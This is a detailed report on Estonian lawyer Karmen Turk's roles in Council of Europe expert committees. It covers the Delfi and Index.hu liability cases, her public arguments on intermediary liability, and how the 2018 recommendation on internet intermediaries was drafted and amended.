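# Karmen Turk's work in Council of Europe expert committees on internet intermediaries, algorithms and human rights

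## Karmen Turk's committee roles and how the committees work

Karmen Turk is an Estonian litigation lawyer who was vice-chair of MSI-NET, a Council of Europe committee of experts on internet intermediaries, in 2016 and 2017. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, separate from the European Union. MSI-NET drafted a recommendation to the governments of the Council's then 47 member states on the roles and responsibilities of internet intermediaries, CM/Rec(2018)2, and a study on algorithms and human rights. Both appeared in March 2018. Thirteen experts had to agree on the texts, so they show what the group could accept and are only indirect evidence of what Turk thought.

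Turk is a partner at the pan-Baltic law firm TRINITI and a visiting lecturer in IT law at the University of Tartu. According to TRINITI's biography *Karmen Turk*, Turk worked as a lawyer for Estonian Public Broadcasting from 2006 to 2008, joined the Estonian Bar in 2009 and has acted in more than 300 disputes over human rights, technology and media. One of them was *Delfi v. Estonia*, in which Turk represented a news portal that the Estonian courts had held liable for its readers' comments. In 2012 Turk and Janno Lahe published an article on whether the limited liability of web hosts extends to the operators of comment sections. Turk also wrote a 2019 article with Maarja Pild in the Estonian law journal *Juridica* on robots and artificial intelligence from a civil-law perspective.

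### Intermediaries, liability and two Convention rights

An internet intermediary is a company or body that connects users, or that carries, hosts, indexes or ranks what others publish online. Intermediaries include access providers, search engines, social networks and online marketplaces. MSI-NET's members argued at length about what the term should cover at their first meeting, and according to the Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2016), they agreed to start with a definition that was "sufficiently broad and neutral". A year later they had a draft that described intermediaries by function and allowed for companies that perform several functions at once.

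Limited liability means that an intermediary is not legally responsible for users' content under set conditions, usually until it knows that the content is illegal. Under the related procedure, notice and takedown, a host that has been told a post is unlawful can no longer claim ignorance, and it keeps its protection only if it removes the post promptly. Deletion is therefore the safer choice in doubtful cases, because leaving a disputed post up carries a legal risk and deleting a lawful one usually carries little or none. In a discussion paper for MSI-NET's first meeting, the Council of Europe's secretariat asked members whether notice and takedown was enough, where it failed to protect human rights, and whether intermediaries were taking on the role of a judge. The paper's reading list included *Delfi*.

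The Council of Europe's *Meeting report* (2017) records that all members and participants at the third meeting agreed that the recommendation must reaffirm limited liability, so that fear of sanctions would not lead companies to restrict content pre-emptively. Turk attended that meeting, so the reported agreement includes Turk.

These rules are based on two articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. Article 10 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and pass on information and ideas without interference by public authorities and regardless of frontiers. Article 8 protects private and family life, the home and correspondence, and the Court has read it to also cover reputation and personal data. A state may restrict either right if the restriction has a basis in law, pursues a legitimate aim and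 is necessary in a democratic society, which includes being proportionate to that aim.

When someone posts an insulting comment about a named person, the commenter and the website can invoke the right to freedom of expression under Article 10, and the person insulted can invoke the right to respect for private life under Article 8. The Convention binds states, not companies, so a user whose post a platform deletes cannot bring a case against the platform at the European Court of Human Rights. States have a negative obligation not to interfere with rights unlawfully and a positive obligation to protect people's rights from interference by other people and companies. Their rules on intermediary liability have to meet both obligations.

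### How an expert committee's draft becomes a standard

Work on a standard of this kind starts with terms of reference from the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body. According to the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on Internet Intermediaries (MSI-NET)* (2015), the ministers asked MSI-NET to draft a recommendation on internet intermediaries and to study how "automated data processing techniques", especially algorithms, affect human rights and how states might regulate them. The mandate ran from 1 January 2016 to 31 December 2017 and provided for four two-day meetings.

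Seven of the thirteen seats went to representatives of governments or member states, designated by the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI). The CDMSI consists of government delegates and supervises the expert committees. The Secretary General appointed the other six members as independent experts in freedom of expression, privacy and internet policy. Other member states could send people at their own expense. The European Union, UNESCO, civil society groups, academics and companies could take part without a vote. Facebook, Google and Twitter sent apologies for the first meeting, after which there was a call for more participation by intermediaries. Facebook sent someone to the second meeting, and the attendance list for the third includes no platform companies.

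A committee member serving as rapporteur drafts a text for the others to discuss and amend. MSI-NET appointed a rapporteur for each of its texts. Government delegates reviewed the first drafts at a CDMSI session that opened in late November 2016, and they stressed that the framework should cover companies' duties as well as states' obligations. The rapporteurs presented revised versions in February 2017, and the members discussed them in March. The members then asked the secretariat to add their changes to the recommendation and send it over the summer to other Council of Europe committees and outside groups for comment. They finalised the text on 18 and 19 September, according to *I&J Executive Director Participates in Finalization of Council of Europe Draft Recommendation* (2017), a notice from Internet & Jurisdiction, a policy organisation whose director, Bertrand de La Chapelle, sat on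 the committee.

After that, the expert committee no longer controls the text. The CDMSI debates the draft and, if satisfied, sends it to the Committee of Ministers "for possible adoption". The Council of Europe's *9th meeting* (2015) uses that phrase for an earlier expert committee's draft. The Committee of Ministers adopted MSI-NET's recommendation in March 2018. In March 2017 the experts agreed that the study should only bring the most important problems to the CDMSI's attention and formulate policy objectives, without laying down norms.

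A recommendation does not bind states, and nobody can sue a government simply for ignoring one. The CDMSI sometimes asks its members how they are carrying out earlier standards; in December 2015, for example, it had before it a compilation of their replies on the safety of journalists. Recommendations have more influence through the European Court of Human Rights, which cites them when it interprets the Convention. In *Delfi*, it drew on a 2011 recommendation about a new notion of media. The Court's judgments bind the state concerned, so a recommendation's reasoning can gain legal force through them. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) records that in October 2023 Patrick Penninckx, then head of the organisation's Information Society Department, told another committee, chaired by Turk, that its draft might become "an important source of reference" for the Court. He was giving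 his expectation for one text, and the Court is free to cite a recommendation, depart from it or leave it out.

### Turk's seats, 2014 to 2023

Turk's committee work began before MSI-NET, in MSI-INT, the committee of experts on cross-border flow of internet traffic and internet freedom. It met from March 2014 to September 2015, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of experts on cross-border flow of Internet traffic (MSI-INT)* page. TRINITI's biography mentions the role, and the Council of Europe's *Report of the working meeting of the MSI-INT* (2014) confirms it, listing Turk among the thirteen members as "Advocate, Triniti Tallinn". Only the first seven names on that list appear with a country, and Turk's is among the other six. This fits the usual division between state representatives and independent experts, and suggests that Turk was one of the independent experts.

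The same report describes some of the drafting. In September 2014, on the margins of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations gathering in Istanbul, Turk met the committee's chair, Oliver Schenk, Gabrielle Guillemin of the free-expression organisation Article 19, and the secretariat. They agreed to propose a set of elements for a recommendation on internet freedom, building on a preliminary text by the rapporteur, Michael Kogler. Under the proposal, states would periodically review internet freedom at home against a list of indicators, including effective judicial review to prevent abuse of executive power. The full committee endorsed the general approach that October. It is impossible to tell how much of the proposal came from Turk.

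MSI-NET's members elected Turk vice-chair in March 2016 and unanimously re-elected her in March 2017 for the rest of the mandate. Wolfgang Schulz, a law professor in Hamburg, was chair both times. The attendance lists alone do not show whether Turk was a state representative or an independent expert, because they do not separate the two. They put "Estonia" after Turk's name, but this does not prove that Turk represented Estonia, because they also put "France" after the name of de La Chapelle, whom the Secretary General had appointed.

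Five members worked for ministries or national agencies, in Germany, Latvia, Russia, Slovenia and Switzerland, which leaves two of the seven state seats unaccounted for. The candidates are Turk and Matthias Kettemann, a researcher in Frankfurt. The Council of Europe's *List of Participants* (2016) adds "Austria" after Kettemann's name, and apart from de La Chapelle, nobody else among the thirteen has such a country label. Turk therefore probably held Estonia's seat, though this is an inference.

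For the next committee, the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Freedom of Expression and Digital Technologies (MSI-DIG)* (2020) explicitly lists Turk under "Representatives of the Member States", for Estonia, and gives her posts at TRINITI and Tartu. State representatives evidently did not need government jobs, since the Netherlands had a university professor in the same group and Ireland had an independent consultant. It would be rash to treat Turk's opinions as those of the Estonian government based on the label alone.

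Turk then chaired MSI-SLP, which prepared a recommendation on strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs), abusive suits that aim to silence critics. Its members elected her at their first meeting on 4 and 5 April 2022, according to the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Strategic Lawsuits against Public Participation held its first meeting* (2022). They re-elected her unanimously at the third meeting, where she was the only candidate, according to the Council of Europe's report. She still chaired the committee at its fourth meeting in October 2023. The Committee of Ministers adopted the recommendation, CM/Rec(2024)2, on 5 April 2024.

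It is less certain whether Turk has sat on a committee since then. She is not in the two newer groups described in the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on Media Regulators in a Platform-Based Environment (MSI-eREG)* (2026) and *Committee of Experts on Safeguarding Media Pluralism in the Online Environment*. Between MSI-SLP and these came MSI-AI, on generative artificial intelligence and freedom of expression, and MSI-eSEC, on online safety. TRINITI's biography of Turk mentions neither MSI-AI nor MSI-eSEC, but this is weak evidence that she wasn't on them, because the biography also omits MSI-DIG, where she certainly had a seat.

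Turk's connection with "automated data processing" at the Council of Europe comes from MSI-NET's algorithms study. She was not a member of MSI-NET's successor, MSI-AUT, which worked on automated data processing and artificial intelligence in 2018 and 2019, though its name could suggest that she was. The Estonian in the Council of Europe's *Committee of Experts on human rights dimensions of automated data processing* (2018) is Luukas Ilves, then deputy director of the Lisbon Council, who chaired MSI-AUT. Schulz, who had served on MSI-NET, became vice-chair.

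### What the vice-chair of MSI-NET did

In its biography of Turk, TRINITI calls her "Co-Chair and expert" of the intermediaries committee, but the official reports list her as "Vice-chair". The committee, MSI-NET, had a single chair, Schulz, and Turk was his deputy.

The reports specify only one duty for the vice-chair, which was to review draft meeting reports. After a meeting, the secretariat sent its draft to the chair and vice-chair for consideration. The other members then received it and had five working days to comment. If nobody objected, the report became final and went to the CDMSI. Turk therefore saw how the secretariat had worded the committee's agreements before most colleagues did. This mattered somewhat because the supervising delegates learned from these reports what the experts had decided, but Turk was only reviewing the secretariat's draft, and any member could comment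 on it afterwards.

Others did the substantive writing. Kettemann was rapporteur for the recommendation, and Ben Wagner, then director of the Centre for Internet and Human Rights at the European University Viadrina in Frankfurt an der Oder, was rapporteur for the algorithms study. The secretariat did part of the work, from the discussion paper that structured the first debate to the version for the summer consultation. Charlotte Altenhöner-Dion, secretary of MSI-NET, briefed the CDMSI on the committee's progress in late 2016 (Council of Europe, 2016).

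Other members offered to support each rapporteur in a small working group. The secretariat did not record their names, so Turk may have helped draft either text. In its reports of March 2016 and March 2017, it attributed no proposal, amendment or objection to her, but it rarely attributed any to individual members. Evidence of her own positions on intermediaries therefore has to come from what she said outside committee meetings.

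## What Turk said in public about intermediaries, 2016–2017

Turk spoke about intermediaries at four public events during MSI-NET's mandate: in Brussels in June 2016, in Nicosia in April 2017, in Tallinn that June and in Geneva that December. Live captions exist for Brussels, Tallinn and Geneva, and they follow her words closely despite some mistakes. The source for Nicosia is a conference report that paraphrases her, apart from one quoted sentence. Much of what she said drew on *Delfi v. Estonia*, a case she had argued and lost, and on a Hungarian case that the same court decided the other way less than eight months later.

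### *Delfi* and the Hungarian case

In January 2006 Delfi, one of Estonia's largest news portals, reported that a ferry company had destroyed a planned ice road to some islands. The European Court of Human Rights, in *Case of Delfi AS v. Estonia* (2015), recounts that the article drew 185 comments, about twenty of which threatened or insulted L., the company's main shareholder. Some called for L. to be lynched, and one combined an antisemitic insult with a wish that L. would burn. Delfi had a button for reporting comments and a filter for obscene words, but these comments stayed up for six weeks, until L.'s lawyers demanded that Delfi remove them and pay about €32,000 in damages. Delfi deleted them the same day but refused to pay.

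The first Estonian court to hear the case sided with Delfi because the national law implementing the EU's e-Commerce Directive limited the liability of hosts. Higher courts disagreed, and the Supreme Court reasoned in 2009 that Delfi was more than a passive technical service, since it invited comments, set the rules for them and earned advertising money from the traffic they brought. L. received the equivalent of €320.

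Delfi complained to Strasbourg that Estonia had violated its freedom of expression. Turk, one of Delfi's two counsel, addressed the judges at the hearing in July 2014. Guillemin (2015), in a critical commentary in *Case Law, Strasbourg*, reported that Delfi lost by 15 votes to 2. The majority found that most of the comments were hate speech or incitement to violence and unlawful on their face. A state could therefore require a large commercial portal to remove them without delay, even if nobody had complained. The judges added that the case did not concern discussion forums, or social media platforms that offer no content of their own, and that notice and takedown could work well in many other cases.

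The Hungarian case began in 2010, when an association of internet content providers criticised two property websites for charging customers after a free trial without warning them. The news portal Index.hu republished the criticism, and readers posted crude insults on both the portal and the association's site. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Magyar Tartalomszolgáltatók Egyesülete and Index.hu Zrt v. Hungary* (2016), the property company sued without first asking for the comments to be removed. The association and the portal deleted them as soon as they learned of the lawsuit, but the Hungarian courts held both liable simply for having made the comments possible. The Court unanimously found a violation of Article 10. In its view, the Hungarian courts had expected "excessive and impracticable forethought" and had never weighed the association's and the portal's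 freedom of expression against the company's reputation.

The cases differed mainly in what the comments said. The Hungarian comments were vulgar opinions about a company's business practices, a matter of public interest, and were neither hate speech nor clearly unlawful. Judge Egidijus Kūris, who voted with the rest, wrote separately that the judgment did not depart from the principles of *Delfi* and that internet companies should not use it to shield themselves from liability.

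### Brussels, June 2016: clarity, but not at any price

Turk made her fullest statement four months after the Hungarian judgment, at EuroDIG, an annual European conference on internet governance. The transcript in EuroDIG's *Intermediaries and human rights* (2016) shows that the moderator, her committee colleague Matthias Kettemann, introduced her as the lawyer from the *Delfi* case and asked what news platforms want. She answered that she was not a news platform, though she had friends who worked at some, and that what they wanted was clarity. She had represented one of these companies, and her answer was partly an account of what they wanted.

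Turk argued that before 2015 Europe had been close to a common standard of notice and takedown, with no duty to police users. Then *Delfi* required a news portal to police its comments on its own initiative. She said that states belonging to both the EU and the Council of Europe faced conflicting rules, because the Strasbourg court now required intermediaries to do policing that the e-Commerce Directive did not require. The Hungarian judgment repaired some of the damage by treating *Delfi* as an exception. But in May 2016 the European Commission agreed a code of conduct on hate speech with large American companies and published plans that made platforms responsible for protecting society's "core values". Turk had no idea how an intermediary was supposed to do that. She concluded that platforms wanted clarity, but not if it made them gatekeepers of all information online.

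Some of this needs correcting. Turk said 17 judges decided against Delfi, but 17 judges sat and two of them dissented. The transcript dates the e-Commerce Directive to 2004, but it is from 2000. Estonia joined the EU in 2004, which may explain the slip. More importantly, the European Court of Human Rights held that Estonia had not violated the Convention by holding Delfi liable, and that the rights of others "may entitle" states to impose such liability. It did not order states to make portals police comments, so a country that gave portals full protection under the directive was not defying the judgment. The companies still had reason to be uncertain, because a national court could now class a portal as a publisher and expect the Strasbourg court to accept it. Dirk Voorhoof, a media law professor who had supported Delfi's request for a Grand Chamber hearing, told WAN-IFRA, the news publishers'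 association, that the ruling had opened the door wide for national authorities to deny publishers limited liability for readers' comments.

Turk's account of the Hungarian case is also a little too favourable. She called its facts very similar to those of *Delfi* and mentioned that the portal had removed the comments on the day it was notified, but Delfi had done that too. The outcomes differed mostly because of the content of the comments, so the judgment is little help to a portal that hosts threats.

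A remote participant suggested that the EU's "safe harbours", the rules that limit intermediaries' liability, were too broad to be compatible with human rights. Turk disagreed. Borrowing a principle from Frank La Rue, a former UN special rapporteur who was on the same panel, she said that nobody should be liable for words they had not said, and that the safe harbours were "just the way they should be". She was willing to discuss whether knowledge of illegal content begins only with a notice or includes wilful blindness, where a company ignores something evident. This was a significant concession, because a portal that leaves calls for a lynching under one of its busiest articles for six weeks could well count as wilfully blind, and Delfi might then have lost under Turk's rule as well. A test of wilful blindness would also give companies less certainty than a test of notice.

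Stefan Herwig, a participant from Berlin, objected in the same session that the existing rules were inconsistent and that users and third parties suffered as a result. He said platforms decided how anonymous their users could be, as if a car manufacturer could decide whether a car needed a licence plate. This is a serious problem for the principle Turk took from La Rue, because if only the author is liable and nobody can find the author, the victim has no remedy. Most of Delfi's commenters used pseudonyms and giving an email address was optional, and the Strasbourg majority treated the difficulty of tracing them as a factor against the portal. Turk did not respond to Herwig in the session.

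When Kettemann asked the panel to describe an ideal system, Turk said she would be content to go back to 2004, or at least to have one lawyer left who could tell an intermediary what its legal risks were. Maud Sacquet, who represented technology companies, wanted the protection extended so that platforms would keep it if they voluntarily searched for illegal content. Turk defended the old rules and did not ask for this extension.

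### Nicosia, April 2017: why courts and regulation would both fail

The following spring Turk spoke at a conference that the Supreme Court of Cyprus and the Council of Europe organised in Nicosia. The Council of Europe lists her talk as "The many facets of intermediaries and respective legal implications". Two of the other speakers, Ineta Ziemele and Robert Spano, had been judges in *Delfi* and questioned counsel at the hearing. In *Freedom of Expression Online* (Bar 2017), Allon Bar, a consultant who had been on the Brussels panel with Turk, recounts what she said.

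Turk's stated aim was for wrongful content to be removed and rightful content left alone. She said Europe was pursuing this through case law and regulation, and that neither was likely to succeed. Courts, in rulings such as *Delfi*, expected companies to find illegal content themselves. Turk argued that the amount of uploaded material was staggering, that no speech was clearly unlawful at first sight, and that finding the unlawful part would take total surveillance. Regulation, in her view, risked being out of date by the time it came into force. It also encouraged companies to remove content rather than protect expression, and left them to make decisions for whole societies without due process or a proper grasp of context.

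The argument from volume is much stronger for the largest platforms than for Delfi. The portal received about 10,000 comments a day, and its representatives told an Estonian court that during the unrest of April 2007 it had removed between 5,000 and 10,000 a day on its own initiative. One moderator could have read the 185 comments under the ferry article in about an hour. Nobody can read everything on YouTube, but software can scan it, and Google's Marco Pancini said in Geneva that December that machine learning caught 98% of the videos the company removed. That figure does not measure how many lawful videos the software flagged. Arnd Haller, Google's legal director for several European countries, conceded in Nicosia that filters worked fairly well for copyright but missed the context of other kinds of content.

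Bertrand de La Chapelle, another member of MSI-NET, asked the speakers how courts could possibly take 92 million decisions in advance. Spano proposed special internet courts that would rule within a day or two. Turk and Ziemele had both said that redress should not be easier online than offline, because due process might suffer.

The claim that no speech is clearly unlawful at first sight is too strong. The European Court of Human Rights found that the comments about L. needed no linguistic or legal analysis to be recognised as unlawful, and Delfi had called them "illicit" earlier in the proceedings. Turk's remark about wilful blindness also implies that some illegality is evident. Bar was paraphrasing Turk, who may have put the point less absolutely. It is easy to defend the weaker claim that moderators with only a few minutes to decide will often be wrong, since judges disagree even after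 years of argument. Several Hungarian courts treated the insults to the property company as unlawful, but the European Court then found that they were not clearly so.

Turk's objection about surveillance was stronger. A portal that must remove hate speech without waiting for a complaint has to check every comment, including the lawful ones. The two dissenting judges in *Delfi*, András Sajó and Nona Tsotsoria, also made this objection. The majority replied that a large portal's duty to limit hate speech "can by no means be equated to 'private censorship'", and that such a portal was better placed than a victim to watch for it. Still, "total surveillance" is a poor description of a newspaper reading the public comments on its own website. The term would fit better if the same duty extended to social networks or private messages, which the judgment did not require.

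The complaint that regulation dates quickly is hard to reconcile with Turk's wish to go back to 2004, because the rules she wanted back were also regulation and had lasted since 2000. General rules about knowledge and removal seem to last, while laws written for a particular kind of company or content may not. Germany's Network Enforcement Act, which threatened large platforms with fines, was still a bill at the time. It became law later in 2017 and gave way to EU rules in 2024.

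Haller warned that the fines in the German bill would push companies even harder to delete doubtful content. Google had an obvious interest in saying so, but Martin Husovec, an academic on the Brussels panel, had said in EuroDIG's discussion that court blocking orders put the same pressure on access providers. In the Hungarian judgment, the court also warned that liability could lead portals to close their comment sections. These are good reasons to expect too much removal, although none of the speakers gave a figure for how much lawful speech is removed.

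The hardest question is who should decide instead. In the keynote, Jean-Marc Sauvé, vice-president of France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, argued for co-regulation, in which private companies help to develop the rules and answer for following them. He thought that no country could confront the largest technology companies alone, and that public regulation was not enough by itself. Ziemele thought notice and takedown was probably the least harmful way for intermediaries to meet their responsibilities, though she too mentioned concerns about private censorship at the request of governments. Her position was close to that of Turk, who had defended notice and takedown in Brussels. But under that system a company still makes the first decision about someone's speech, usually without hearing the author. If the lack of due process is a decisive objection to regulation, it applies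 to Turk's preferred system as well, unless that system gives users a way to appeal.

### Tallinn and Geneva, 2017: courts and remedies

Turk moderated the workshop in Tallinn in June, where she mostly introduced speakers and passed on questions. EuroDIG's *Realizing rights online* (2017) also contains four "messages" from the session, including one against states delegating the protection of human rights to intermediaries. Maarja Pild, Turk's colleague at TRINITI, wrote the messages as the session's reporter, so they are not Turk's statements. The message on delegation closely follows Kettemann's presentation of the committee's draft.

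Her own remarks were short. Asked about long-term solutions, she named the rule of law, with courts, transparency and public decisions. She accepted that people harmed online need quick remedies, and wondered how courts could provide them so that private companies would not make the decisions alone. Rachel Pollack of UNESCO asked whether the recent alarm about fake news had influenced the committee. Turk answered that human rights standards should be written for the long term, or they would only be a reply to "yesterday's news". When someone raised self-regulation and co-regulation, she said that, "very subjectively", she always feared that over-incentivised intermediaries were comparable to totalitarian regimes, but did not elaborate. The comparison is hard to defend literally, since a platform can't imprison anyone, but it shows how strongly she felt about the incentives she had criticised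 in Nicosia.

Turk spoke as vice-chair of MSI-NET and presented its draft recommendation at the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Geneva on 18 December, so her praise for the draft is weaker evidence of her personal views than what she said in Brussels. The captions in the Forum's *OF37 Council of Europe Intermediaries* (2017) do not reliably identify speakers. They attribute to Turk an answer about the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women that sounds more like one from a representative of the organisation. Turk was probably the unnamed panellist who described hours of argument over which vulnerable groups to name, since the question was addressed to her.

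She began with the case law, which she thought had improved since *Delfi*. After the Hungarian case, she cited one that appears in the captions as "Bick versus Sweden". This is almost certainly *Pihl v. Sweden* (2017), in which the Court rejected a complaint about a defamatory comment on a small association's blog. The association had removed the comment the day after the victim complained. She then mentioned a case about Google and a threshold of serious harm, which matches *Tamiz v. the United Kingdom* (2017), a case about comments on Google's blogging service. All these cases are compatible with *Delfi*, because none involved incitement to violence by readers of a large commercial portal.

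Turk stressed the draft's focus on functions, as Digital Watch's summary of the session, *Council of Europe* (2017), also records. She contrasted this with the e-Commerce Directive, which she said treated each company as a single unit. That isn't quite right, since the directive has separate rules for transmitting, caching and hosting, and one company can do all three.

An audience member asked whether companies should have to define concepts such as "hate speech" in their terms of service as precisely as a law would. Turk called the legality of content a sinkhole that nobody could get out of without about eight years in the courts. *Delfi* had taken nine. She said the way forward was transparency and remedies, which could start with a simple explanation but had to end with access to a court. She also said that states could not go on delegating the assessment of legality to companies, as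 they had for the past five or six years. Access to a court would partly address the difficulty with notice and takedown, because the company that first decided on the content would no longer have the final say.

### How the argument has fared since 2017

The Strasbourg court has since moved further from Turk's position. In *Sanchez v. France* (2023), the Grand Chamber upheld, by 13 votes to 4, the conviction of a French politician who had not promptly removed other people's anti-Muslim comments from his public Facebook page. The judges relied partly on the fact that he was a politician in an election campaign, and they noted that there were only about fifteen comments, too few to excuse the delay. The ruling concerned the account holder, not Facebook, but it extended liability for other people's words to someone who was neither a publisher nor a business.

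EU legislation has been closer to her views. The Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022 and fully in force since February 2024, kept the limited liability of hosts and the ban on general monitoring obligations. It also addressed the question about knowledge that Turk had left open in Brussels. A notice gives a host knowledge only if a diligent provider could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination, which assumes, contrary to what Bar reported from Nicosia, that some content is recognisably illegal. Hosts must give users reasons for removing their posts. Online platforms, apart from the smallest, must also handle complaints and take part in out-of-court dispute settlement, and users can still go to court. This is close to the system of remedies she described in Geneva. However, companies still decide first, and the largest must assess and reduce risks to society, which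 resembles the role of protecting "core values" that she had objected to.

The biggest setback came from the EU's Court of Justice in December 2025. In *Russmedia*, an advertisement on a Romanian marketplace website falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. The operator removed it within an hour of her complaint, which is how notice and takedown should work. The judges nevertheless held that the operator was jointly responsible for the personal data in the advertisement and that the e-Commerce Directive did not exempt it from its duties under data protection law. Before publishing advertisements, the operator must identify those that contain sensitive data, check who the advertiser is, and refuse those that concern someone else unless that person has explicitly consented or another legal exception applies. For this kind of content, the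 operator has become the gatekeeper that Turk warned about in Brussels, and the identity check resembles Herwig's licence plate. The ruling concerns advertisements on a marketplace, and how far it applies to social networks and comment sections is still open to argument. The Digital Services Act leaves data protection law intact, so replacing the old directive does not by itself remove the problem.

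## The 2018 recommendation on internet intermediaries

The Committee of Ministers adopted CM/Rec(2018)2 on 7 March 2018. It has a preamble and nearly 60 guidelines in two chapters, one on the obligations of states and one on the responsibilities of companies. Matthias Kettemann, the rapporteur, submitted a first draft in September 2016 and a revision in February 2017. MSI-NET finalised its version at its last meeting, on 19 September 2017. Government delegates on the CDMSI then changed several provisions, including some on censorship and surveillance.

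### What the experts agreed

At their second meeting, in September 2016, the members chose a broad definition of intermediaries based on function. The Council of Europe's report of that meeting also notes a trend away from limited liability and a need to reaffirm the rule to protect human rights. In March 2017 the members stressed that the recommendation would not cover companies' rights and responsibilities when they "engage in editorial functions", according to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 3rd meeting* (2017). The same report records that "all members and participants" wanted limited liability reaffirmed.

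This statement is the closest the minutes come to recording Turk's own position, since they attribute no arguments to individual members. Twelve of the thirteen experts were present, along with officials from the European Commission and four governments, the European Broadcasting Union, several academics and the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi). People with such different interests could all agree that fear of sanctions should not lead companies to delete lawful posts, and still disagree about whether a news portal's comment section deserves protection, which was the issue in *Delfi*.

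Turk presented the draft to the CDMSI in June 2017. The Council of Europe's *12th meeting of the Steering Committee on Media and Information Society* (2017) records that the delegates liked the definition but wanted a stronger chapter on companies, with "broader duties of care", particularly for large and dominant ones. The public could comment until 25 August, according to the Resource Centre on Media Freedom in Europe's *Council of Europe seeks comments on draft recommendations*.

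The experts received 23 sets of comments from member states, other Council of Europe committees, civil society and academia. According to the Council of Europe's *MSI-NET 4th meeting* (2017), they accepted most of the amendments that Kettemann and the secretariat had prepared in response, and made four further improvements. They clarified the standards for urgent restrictions without a court order, added detail on notices, and strengthened the guarantees on complaints and review. They also added that large companies should develop standards and codes of ethics against abusive language, hatred and incitement to violence, in line with what the government delegates had asked for in June.

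### How the wording changed

Two ideas changed from version to version: that states should not make companies act as judges, and that officials should not informally pressure companies. The table compares Kettemann's two drafts with the experts' final text, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2017x)xx of the Committee of Ministers to member states*, and the adopted text, the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2018)2 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018).

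| Version | Companies as judges | Informal pressure |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | States may not give companies "quasi-judicial functions without proper safeguards" or require them to assess whether content is lawful | Companies "should object to invitations to assume such functions" |
| February 2017 | States may not delegate tasks that oblige companies to balance fundamental rights | States may not apply pressure "through extra-legal means" if violations of rights are likely to follow |
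| 19 September 2017 | States may not "seek to absolve themselves" from their ultimate obligation to protect rights | States should not use "informal means" to get around the protections of formal proceedings |
| 7 March 2018 | States "have the ultimate obligation" to protect rights | States should not exert pressure "through non-legal means" |

The ban on delegating the balancing of rights to companies disappeared from the draft between February and September 2017. The minutes record no reason, but the ban was hard to reconcile with limited liability. Under the February draft, a host could be liable if it did not promptly remove illegal content after a notice. To protect itself, the host had to judge whether the content was illegal, but under the same draft states should not compel companies to do this. The final text is more consistent, but it omits the committee's most direct objection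 to private censorship.

The changes on informal pressure are harder to rank. Under the February wording, an official could argue that a request was unlikely to violate anyone's rights. The September wording covered all informal means, but only when used to get around formal proceedings. The adopted sentence has neither condition, but it covers only "pressure". A request made without pressure still falls under the preceding sentence, which requires a legal basis for any request that interferes with human rights. The February preamble also warned that informal agreements between companies and public authorities were undermining limited liability, but this passage was gone by September.

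The CDMSI approved the recommendation at its meeting of 5 to 8 December 2017. According to the Council of Europe's *13th meeting of Steering Committee on Media and Information Society (CDMSI)* (2017), the delegates started from a version that already reflected member states' comments since September, and amended it further. Several of the resulting changes gave state authorities more room:

- The experts had wanted a court or an independent authority to authorise all surveillance. The approved text requires only "effective external oversight", which can come afterwards.
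- The experts had set general conditions for exceptions to the rule that states need an order before they demand a removal. The approved text names two exceptions, for content that is illegal in any context and for urgent cases.
- The experts had asked states and companies to cooperate in blocking copies of content that a court or independent authority had already found illegal. The approved text extends this to all content that is illegal by law.

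Other changes protected companies. The experts had observed that disproportionate sanctions lead to the removal of lawful content, and the approved text includes an instruction to keep sanctions proportionate. Many of the provisions on companies also changed from "must" to "should" between December and March. For example, complaint procedures "must allow for" an impartial review in the December version, but "should" in the March version. The recommendation was never going to be binding, so the change in wording probably makes little practical difference.

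### What states should do

A state that wants a company to restrict content has to meet the usual conditions of Article 10. Officials should also obtain an order from a court, or from an independent authority whose decisions a court can review. Content such as child sexual abuse material needs no order because it is illegal in any context. The exception for urgent cases refers to the conditions in Article 10 but does not define urgency, so a government could apply it too broadly.

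States should not directly or indirectly impose a general obligation to monitor content, including by software. A host may be liable only if it fails to act "expeditiously" once it becomes aware that content is illegal. Notices are one way of becoming aware, but the wording allows for others. States should not design notice procedures that encourage companies to delete lawful content, for example by setting very short deadlines. A public authority should make its own assessment that content is illegal before sending a notice.

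The recommendation also protects platforms that moderate voluntarily. If a platform removes posts under its own terms of service, states should not treat this as control that makes it liable for the posts it leaves up. Otherwise, a platform that moderates carefully could be worse off than one that never looks at its users' posts.

It is less clear how the recommendation would apply to a company like Delfi, because a court could use its provisions to support either side. The preamble counts space for users' content on a traditional media site as an intermediary service, which favours the company. But where a company plays a "curatorial or editorial role", states should adjust its duties to that role, in line with the 2011 recommendation on a new notion of media, which the European Court of Human Rights cited in *Delfi*. The recommendation therefore treats editorial functions, which the experts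 had set aside in March 2017, as a reason for heavier duties.

Finally, states should guarantee an effective remedy when a company violates someone's rights. The remedy can be an apology, a correction, compensation or the restoration of a post. Users should be able to go to court if the company's own procedure fails, or if they prefer a court.

### What companies should do

The adopted heading of the second chapter describes intermediaries' duties as "responsibilities" that "States should aim to ensure". Because the Convention binds only states, the chapter relies on the United Nations' guiding principles on business and human rights, under which companies should respect human rights whether or not the state does. The responsibility applies to companies of every size, but those with a greater impact should take greater precautions.

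Companies should publish their rules in plain language and give users advance notice of changes. They should explain how their algorithms select and personalise content, including the data and criteria they use. Their regular transparency reports should cover removals based on state orders, private complaints and the companies' own rules.

Under the adopted text, companies may restrict lawful content under their own policies. This is a major change from the first draft, under which they were not supposed to impose restrictions that "go beyond the requirements of the law". A forum for cancer patients could hardly have removed lawful insults under that rule. Companies should apply their rules openly and without discrimination, use the least restrictive technical means, and tell users what they have removed and why. Moderators should have training, decent working conditions, access to legal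 advice and enough time to assess content.

The recommendation accepts that automated tools help stop people from re-uploading content that a company has already restricted, but warns that they are poor at assessing context. For example, a news report may contain the same video as a terrorist's post. It therefore says companies should provide human review "where appropriate", which leaves them a lot of discretion.

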